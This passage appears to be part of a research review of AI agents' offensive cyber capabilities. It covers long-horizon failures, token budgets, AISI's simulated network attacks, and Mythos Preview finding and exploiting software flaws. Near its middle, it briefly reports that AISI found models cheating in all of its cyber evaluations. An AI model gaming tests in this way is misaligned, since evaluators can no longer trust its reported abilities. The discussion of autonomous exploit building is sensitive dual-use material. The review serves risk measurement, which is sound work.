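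In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four leading open-weight models search for answers to difficult questions, with up to 100 turns per attempt. The models often gave up or gave an uncertain, wrong answer long before the context window was full. GLM-4.7 did this in 58% of its attempts on one set of questions. This happened even on questions that the same model usually got right, and it became more common as failed searches piled up in the record.

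Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely helped, lowering the rate from 58.2% to 57.8%. Having the scaffold replace the record with a summary each time it reached a set length worked much better, raising the model's accuracy from 34% to 49%. Some of this gain probably came from extra work, because the model's average number of tool calls per question also rose, from 28 to 63.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a similar decline in web agents. Their success rates could fall from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came with a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

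Summaries meant to preserve context can also lose it. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a scaffold that summarises at regular intervals often does so mid-subtask, erasing information the model still needs.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the main evidence against the view that long records cause these failures. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date over as many as 32 operations. In one version, the models saw the whole history. In another, they performed the same operations but saw only the recent turns and a short record of the current state. Success fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal concluded that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the text.

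This result may be compatible with Xia and colleagues' result, because the two studies removed different things. Xia's search agents lost mostly old results, many of them useless, while Mittal's models lost earlier work that they may have needed. The record of an attack contains both kinds of material. Mittal's models were also older or smaller, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer models may respond differently.

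### Poor search

An attacker on an unfamiliar network sees far more places to look than they have time to examine, so they have to decide which leads to follow and when to give up on each.

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, researchers at Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz tested agents with and without this problem. They used ten websites, each with a hidden flag and a flaw modelled on a real security failure. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received one site at a time, all three solved the same nine. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost $1 to $10, including failed attempts.

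The researchers then asked the agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted the sites. The agents often found several flags, but not all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to investigate a promising lead in depth. An experienced human tester, by contrast, narrowed the search whenever something looked interesting.

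Some of the extra cost was unavoidable, because the agents now had to find the vulnerable sites themselves. Wiz Research and Irregular don't report how much longer the wider search would take a person, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from poor choices.

The agents also had trouble changing their approach. To solve the tenth site, they needed to look for leaked passwords in public code on GitHub, a separate website. None of them considered this, and they kept attacking the site directly.

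Something similar happened when Wiz used an agent to investigate a real break-in at a customer. The agent began with three web directories from an initial scan, made about 500 tool calls over an hour and did not find how the attacker had got in. A human investigator who had watched the agent fail then ran a scan with a much longer list of possible addresses, and found a management page with a default password in about five minutes. Because the human had these advantages, the case is better evidence that the agent stuck too closely to its starting information than that people are faster.

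Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, measured how much agents gain from being told where to look. One part of their test contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are not on the intended route. The score for the networks depends on how many of the target machines an agent takes over, so it includes partial progress. The best of the six agents, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, had these average success rates:

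| Information given to the agent | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting address only | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Also the vulnerable pages, or a network map | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Also the type of flaw, or specific weaknesses on the network | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on the web applications, and the other five agents improved too. Without this help, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

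Giving the agents a map of the network made little difference. None gained as much as one percentage point, and some did worse. When they also knew the specific weaknesses, all six did better than with the starting address alone. This suggests that they had more trouble deciding which machines mattered than finding machines, although knowing the weaknesses also makes the attack itself easier. In one network, the agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords they needed to continue.

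Poor search can't explain everything, because GPT-5.5 still failed on two thirds of the web flaws when it knew which pages to attack.

### Late feedback

An agent gets an immediate sign of success when an input crashes a program, but a bad decision early in an attack chain may have no visible effect until much later. Irregular lists dead-end plans among the failures for CyScenarioBench. Every step of such a plan may appear to work until the last one, and the agent then has to work out which of many earlier decisions was wrong.

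Agents check their own work less well without a clear signal of success. Wiz Research and Irregular found that, without flags, agents reported more false alarms, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling useful access from noise. Heelan's trial also had no automatic check, and in the 100 runs with the smaller body of code, o3 found the known flaw eight times and produced 28 false reports.

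McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of feedback outside security. They let six models submit answers repeatedly and told them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On one set of software repairs, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three tests, feedback had no statistically significant effect on success.

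This experiment compared feedback with no feedback, rather than early feedback with late feedback. There was also no equivalent experiment for hacking, because the agent always learned whether it had succeeded in AISI's security tests. Mittal's tasks better reflect the problem of an undetected early mistake. The models typically made their first error about a third of the way through and rarely recovered. But this is partly due to the tasks' design, since one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong.

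Late feedback could also make long attacks harder to learn. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a thirty-step chain, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will earn it about once in 800 attempts. The reward also doesn't show which steps were important. Developers can reward partial progress, but they must first decide what counts as progress. This argument is based on arithmetic and how reinforcement learning works, not on a direct comparison of training on short and long attacks.

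Models may also fail at long attacks because their training data contains too few complete examples. Many reports of individual flaws are public, but organisations seldom publish a full record of a break-in, including the attacker's dead ends and changes of plan. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without such records and compare them on long attacks.

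However, feedback in long attacks isn't always late. A login usually succeeds or fails immediately, and an agent can use each result to choose its next step. In one of the Wiz and Irregular challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed a 23-step attack on a site with good public documentation. Late feedback has the least direct evidence of the four causes, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* leaves open whether extra computing power helps less when feedback is late, noisy or absent.

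### Small budgets

Long tasks usually need more tokens, steps, time and money than short ones, so a tester's limit on any of these stops them first. The agent then looks unable to complete long attacks, even if it was still making progress.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, which tended to level off.

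AISI later found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on self-contained tasks from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI puts the longest task in that suite at 12 hours.

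Small budgets may also have lowered the scores in AgentCyberRange. Agents had at most 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, with a limit of two hours for either. The average web application contained about seven flaws, which left around 20 steps for each flaw. This may be one reason GPT-5.5 failed on so many flaws even when it had their locations. In the networks, another model, GLM-5.1, worked for an average of 111 minutes per attempt, so many of its attempts must have come close to the time limit. Liu, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets might raise the scores.

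To estimate how many failures were due to early stopping, we can ask what share of them turned into successes when the budget grew. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, provide two such comparisons for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model. One uses the puzzles in *Cybench*, and the other uses questions about past attacks that the agent answers by searching a company's security logs. The 2024 results from Stanford and US AISI provide two more:

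| Model and test | Success with smaller budget | Success with larger budget | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *Cybench* | 17.5% (15 turns) | 25% (100 messages) | 9% |
| o1-preview, *Cybench* | 10% (15 turns) | 26% (100 messages) | 18% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, *Cybench* | 76.1% ($0.80) | 86.4% ($2.10) | 43% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, security logs | 73.0% ($2.10) | 73.9% ($4.20) | 3% |

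The 2024 figures probably overstate the effect of the budget, because US AISI also supplied better tools and repaired some of the tasks. The 43% figure is more reliable because Kassianik and colleagues counted which successes in the larger-budget runs had cost no more than $0.80, so different luck in a second set of runs can't explain the gain. But that figure describes a model that averaged 145 tool calls per puzzle. GPT-5.5 made about 21 and had already solved most of its puzzles below the lower limit.

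Early stopping may therefore account for anywhere from a few per cent to more than two fifths of failures, depending on the model, the task and the limit. Of the AISI tasks still unsolved at 10 million tokens, at least 8% needed only a larger budget. That share would be 16% if half of all the tasks were still unsolved at that point.

The share is harder to estimate for complete attacks. Any attempt at The Last Ones with much less than 30 million tokens had little chance of finishing, but a larger budget would not have been enough for every model. McFadyen and colleagues report that three of five models were still progressing at the 100-million-token limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off well short of the end.

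A stronger model may also need fewer tokens. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest self-contained tasks with 2.5 million tokens. More tool calls don't make up for poor search. On the security logs, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450. The logs have been public for years and models can answer some of the questions from memory, so better searching may not explain the whole difference.

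*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) nevertheless predicts that the number of tokens attackers can process will limit them more than the number of hackers they employ. This prediction is based on an experiment in which GPT-5.2 built exploits for all six test scenarios. The experiment is good evidence about writing exploits, but not about carrying out a complete attack.

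### Model, scaffold or test

These failures can be sorted by what fixes them. If the same agent succeeds with a larger budget, the test's budget was the limit. If the same model succeeds with different software around it, the original software, or scaffold, was the limit. If only a better model succeeds, the model was probably the limit.

Small budgets are clearly a limit set by the test. Late feedback is partly one too, since a tester can choose whether to confirm each step, but that choice doesn't exist on a real network.

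For the other causes, the most useful evidence comes from Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*. They examined 200 failed runs by five existing agents:

| Main cause of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tools or incorrect commands | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgotten information | 18% |
| Committing to one route too early | 16% |
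| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to connect the stages of an attack | 12% |

The first two causes are mostly limits of the scaffold. When the researchers gave one agent better instructions for its tools, its success rate on web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Better tools could fix 68% of the failures on these challenges, which usually took one to three steps. On a simulated Windows network that required five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained. The researchers categorized the failures based on their own reading of the logs, and none of the categories covers runs that ended because of a limit.

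Agents forget information because of limits in both the scaffold and the model. Summaries helped GLM-4.7 without any change to the model, but the model had also been giving up with plenty of room left in its context window. When Deng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the five agents' scores on the web challenges also rose, from 27–39% to 40–49%. The gap between the agents narrowed, which suggests that some scaffolds had been making up for weaknesses in the older model.

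Poor search is the hardest of these problems to attribute to either the model or its scaffold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex also had trouble ordering and adapting its steps, but added that a different scaffold might do better. Deng and colleagues built a scaffold to improve how agents choose between routes, and agents using it took over four of the five machines in the Windows network. With the older scaffolds, the same models had taken over at most two. But when Liu, Dai and colleagues tried the new scaffold on attack chains that none of their six agents had completed, it failed too. Agents using it still did not search captured machines thoroughly for the passwords they needed to continue.

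## Spring 2026: the first complete runs of long simulated attacks

In March 2026, no AI model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which tests agents on a whole attack chain. By mid-May, two models had completed it. One of them had also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated attack, which targets an industrial site.

### From a foothold to the whole network

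AISI first adapted its security tests from public capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own networks because the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network.

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of one network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts inside the network without any passwords or other credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network.

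AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, gives a rough estimate of 20 hours for a human to complete all 32 steps. A few weeks earlier, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had put the figure at 14 hours.

The steps also differ in length. In the March study, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, about two thirds, but these would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours. The other ten would take about eight hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each of the first 22.

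Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but they lead to an industrial control system, which uses computers to run physical equipment. In the March study, the newest models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three.

### Three complete runs in ten, then six

Before April, agents had been getting further into The Last Ones without reaching the end. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and completed the attack in three of its ten runs.

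In May, AISI reported results for a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. The table shows its results with 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average steps, The Last Ones | Complete runs, The Last Ones | Complete runs, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | None |
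| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the May post. AISI's first report on the model, at the end of April, listed two complete runs in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The May chart labels the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so AISI may have tested a different version the second time. The one extra success in ten could also be luck.

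By either figure, GPT-5.5 came close to the first Mythos checkpoint about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes against six would still appear more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, because no earlier model had finished it. AISI concluded that ability can improve notably without a new model release.

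The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower's network, before industrial skills could matter, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The result is more useful for showing that step counts can be a misleading measure of difficulty, since this seven-step attack went unsolved for longer than one with 32 steps.

### Where the failed runs stopped

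The sudden appearance of complete runs fits the pⁿ formula. With 32 equally hard steps, an agent would need a 96% success rate per step to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten.

The failed runs fit this simple picture less well. The first Mythos checkpoint completed about 220 steps over its ten runs, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged. If every step were equally hard, they would have stopped after about 12. This suggests the agent got through the early steps fairly reliably and then failed at a few harder ones later in the chain, where the steps also take people longest.

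The numbers don't show why those steps were hard. AISI cautions that a stalled run looks the same whether the agent lacked the security skill for a particular step or could no longer sustain its planning over a long attack.

Results from shorter tasks offer some evidence about what had improved. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two of the five attempts. They also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, and used fewer tokens to solve them. The gains in tasks solved and in consistency were largest on the harder tasks. Completing each step more consistently would help an agent finish a long chain even if it planned no better than before. However, the researchers couldn't analyse The Last Ones this way because it is a single task.

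### What 100 million tokens bought

The budget for these runs was 40 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in its standard tests of self-contained tasks. A full run still cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI.

In April, the average number of steps was still rising when runs reached the limit, so the scores are minimums. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger budget.

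Although the older models completed more steps with more tokens, they would probably have needed far larger budgets to finish the attack. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens gave Opus 4.6 about six extra steps. In the March study, steps rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so another six would take a billion tokens. At that pace, Opus 4.6 would need around 40 billion tokens to average 32 steps, costing more than $30,000 per run. Some runs would finish with fewer tokens, but the later steps are longer, so this estimate may be too low.

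Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, about as many as Opus 4.6 would complete with a billion at this pace. Two months of model development therefore had roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos checkpoint's curve, by contrast, flattened before 100 million tokens, at a high average score but short of full marks. They counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, the score rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, one percentage point is about a third of a step.

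This result qualifies AISI's statement in May that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The newest checkpoint's runs that hadn't finished by 100 million tokens were mostly stuck, so extending them would have helped little. Starting again might have helped more. If each run has a 60% chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of two will succeed 84% of the time.

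METR (2026) concludes from cases like these that a single score is adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but that when spending more raises the score substantially, the measure has to account for the amount spent.

### A doubling time of 8 months, then 4.7

AISI estimates its time horizon from its suite of self-contained tasks because the two ranges are too few to fit a curve. The suite had 95 tasks when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. The hardest typically require at least ten years' experience.

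AISI measures the trend using the 80% horizon, giving every model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to get a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, or almost 6 times a year, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

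The fit uses few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, not counting Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks over the same period. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024.

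The agreement among the three estimates makes it more likely that horizons were doubling in months rather than years. It is weaker evidence that the horizon measures the right thing, because all three use human time to measure difficulty.

Around the start of July, AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about three months. This is only a rough estimate, because AISI's comparison covered a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate did.

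The trend steepens because newer models make better use of a large budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most and makes progress look slower. AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget chosen for the test. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had not posted a newer estimate of the trend on its blog.

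### When a model passes every long task

A tester needs some tasks that are too long for a model to find the length at which its success rate falls to 80%. AISI had almost no such tasks left. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt with a 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

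A model with an 80% horizon of 20 hours could produce these results, and so could one with a horizon of 200 hours. The fitted curve still gives an estimate, but its upper error bar is very large because the data don't show where success begins to fall. AISI acknowledges that the tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would drop on longer ones.

AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the limit, the strongest models now fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the calculation depends partly on models running out of tokens before they finish.

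AISI has timed few people on the six long tasks, so the task lengths rest largely on expert estimates. A different six tasks could also have been easier or harder for AI, which would have moved the horizon up or down.

Even the lower end of the estimate is hard to interpret. In July, AISI estimated the time horizon of frontier models at roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more under the same limit. The two-hour figure may describe the trend across several models rather than the best model. Failures on shorter tasks could also lower a fitted curve. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

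Some successes may also reflect cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets credit without solving the intended problem, its score overstates the skill the task was meant to test.

### Twelve expert hours in ten minutes

GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. Digital Today reports that the task could take a human security expert about 12 hours.

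The person may spend much of the 12 hours reading unfamiliar code, which a model can read in seconds. GPT-5.5 did not have to follow a plan or remember its findings over 12 hours.

Human time also understates how much harder The Last Ones is for an AI than a self-contained task. Experts estimated that the longest self-contained task would take a human 12 hours and The Last Ones 20. Mythos Preview solved the 12-hour task every time with at most 2.5 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million, and the two Mythos checkpoints finished it in only three of ten runs and six of ten runs.

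AISI found that the tokens agents need, across its security tasks and METR's software tasks, rise roughly in proportion to the time humans need, or a little more slowly. By that rule, going from 12 hours of human work to 20 should take about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens, but it actually took at least 12 times as many.

This comparison is some of the best evidence that the gap between bounded tasks and attack chains still existed in the strongest models of spring 2026, but it isn't a controlled experiment. AISI says individual tasks vary a good deal around its rule, and both figures for human time could be wrong. The range also contains 32 steps of several kinds, any one of which might be unusually hard for a model.

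The time a task takes people can also understate how hard it is for a model. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Yet both models solved the longest tasks almost every time, so many of the expert tasks they failed would probably take people less time. Those tasks may have required an unusual idea or rare knowledge.

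### Networks with nobody watching

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders, none of the defensive tools that companies commonly install, and no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. In 2025, Ghanem had described poor coverage of defensive monitoring as one shortcoming of puzzles, and The Last Ones had the same shortcoming.

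The missing penalty matters most in a long attack. An agent in the range can try fifty wrong passwords and use up only tokens, but on the museum's network those attempts might lock the account and prompt someone in IT to check the ticket server.

If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting them out at each step, an agent that made no mistakes would finish a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. The 5% is invented, and real defenders often take much longer to respond, but the example shows why a success rate from an unwatched network doesn't carry over directly to a watched one. Many of the retries that let a failing agent recover in a range would also give defenders another chance to notice it.

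The network was also easier because AISI's experts had arranged its flaws into a chain, which guaranteed that the agent had a route to find. AISI later contrasted this small, weakly defended network with Zero Energy, the hardened range of December 2026, which it built without deliberately planting a route.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access to the network, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and planned new ones with active monitoring, software that looks for intruders on each machine, and incident response during the attack.

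## Spring 2026: finding a flaw compared with exploiting it

The Last Ones tests whether an agent can link weaknesses that AISI's experts have already arranged into a route. Anthropic's main claims for Mythos Preview in April 2026 were instead that it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into exploits. Epoch AI warns against treating finding and exploiting flaws as one ability, because an attack needs both and a model can be much better at one than the other.

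### Flaws that an attacker can't use

A real flaw can be useless to an attacker. A museum's ticket software might mishandle group bookings, but if the museum has switched group bookings off, nobody can reach the faulty code. Another flaw might let an attacker crash the server but not take control of it. Protections can also limit what an attacker can do with one flaw. For example, operating systems randomize where they keep things in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory needs a second flaw to find out where to write.

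Flaws that can't be exploited seem to be common. In the ExploitGym test, agents try to use 898 known flaws to run their own code on the target. The test's creators told Epoch AI that they thought only 60–70% of the flaws allowed this, even with standard protections switched off.

Researchers can also dismiss a flaw too early. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that a standard protection should have kept attackers from exploiting. The protection happened not to cover that piece of code, and the Anthropic researchers might have missed this gap if Mythos Preview had not built a working exploit.

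Attackers sometimes don't have to find a flaw themselves, because a published patch shows where it was and many organisations are slow to install the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to such flaws.

### BountyBench: finding was harder

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested finding, exploiting and repairing separately. They set up 25 real open-source systems with 40 flaws for which bug-bounty programmes had paid between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

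- Detect: the agent gets the code and any running servers, and must find a flaw and write an exploit that demonstrates it.
- Exploit: the agent also gets a description of the flaw and a program that checks for a particular result.
- Patch: the agent gets the description and must change the code so that a known exploit fails and the system still works.

With up to three attempts per task, the highest scores among eight agents were 12.5% on Detect (five of the 40 flaws), 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. Different agents led on different tasks, but OpenAI's Codex, running the model o3, showed a similar pattern on its own, with 12.5% on Detect, 47.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch.

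Detect also required an exploit, so the difference between the first two scores shows how much knowing the flaw helped. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that five agents found flaws worth $5,855 in bounties without help, and $10,275 when the agents knew only the general type of flaw.

One of the flaws, in a web service called Lunary, shows why a description could help so much. A user could delete another customer's project because the code did not check who owned it. Exploiting this takes little more than logging in and requesting the deletion, but somebody first has to notice that the check is missing.

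The Detect scores may be too low, because an agent that found a real flaw outside the list would often get no credit. The Patch scores are probably too high, because automatic checks can pass bad repairs, as the study of DARPA's contest found. Neither problem affects the Exploit scores, and the Detect scores would have to be several times higher to match them.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

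Anthropic saw the opposite pattern in browsers and operating systems, which have far stronger protections. In March 2026 it described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers test heavily.

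The model assigned the severity ratings. Outside experts had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed those reports.

The improvement in exploitation was much clearer. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The exploits attacked the engine running by itself, so they were not complete takeovers of Firefox.

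Another of Anthropic's tests allows a rough comparison of finding flaws and exploiting them. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step scale, with full control of the program as the top grade. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, one in the third and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest grades and a handful in the next two, and it gained full control in ten cases. That is at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 caused, but the larger change was in full takeovers, which rose from none to ten. Still, fewer than 2% of Mythos Preview's crashes led to full control.

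Mythos Preview also combined two, three or four flaws in nearly a dozen cases to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. One browser exploit used four flaws and escaped two layers of isolation.

Mythos Preview found many flaws that it could not exploit. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but the kernel's protections blocked every attempt to exploit them. It also failed to exploit a memory flaw in software that isolates virtual machines from each other.

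People gave little help with the search. Mythos Preview ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and separate copies then examined the highest-ranked files, each with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. People were more involved in the most serious browser attacks, where the model built the initial exploits without help and researchers then worked with it to make them more damaging.

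A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. One Linux exploit, built from a public report of a flaw, took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

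### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). There is good evidence for a jump, though its size is uncertain.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no public test was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Their count of published high- or critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much spending.

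The security company AISLE tried to show that much smaller models could do part of the work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and one model explained it fully and another partly.

Fort's follow-up test makes the first result much less impressive. Six models examined the faulty FreeBSD function and a repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. A program that called all code vulnerable would have done just as well on the original test. Fort argues that the system around the model has to filter out these false alarms, and that this system, rather than the model, is hard to copy.

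Showing a model the right function also removes much of the work, since someone searching an operating system must first decide which of its many thousands of functions to examine. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw went further and told the models which kind of arithmetic problem to consider. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test without such a precise description, in which no model correctly found the flaw when given the whole file and none did so reliably when given only the function.

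Other results are better for the older models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. On two of the other flaws, both models got only part of the answer. Scanning a file cost less than $30, close to the average of just under $20 for Anthropic's OpenBSD runs. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw for less than $100, using a small OpenAI model and its own scanning system. This suggests that a good scaffold can help choose where to look, at least for the FreeBSD flaw, which is easier than the OpenBSD one.

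AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security products, and all three knew which flaws they were looking for. Software maintainers have reported results from searches where the flaws were not known in advance, but these results conflict. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of these to Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

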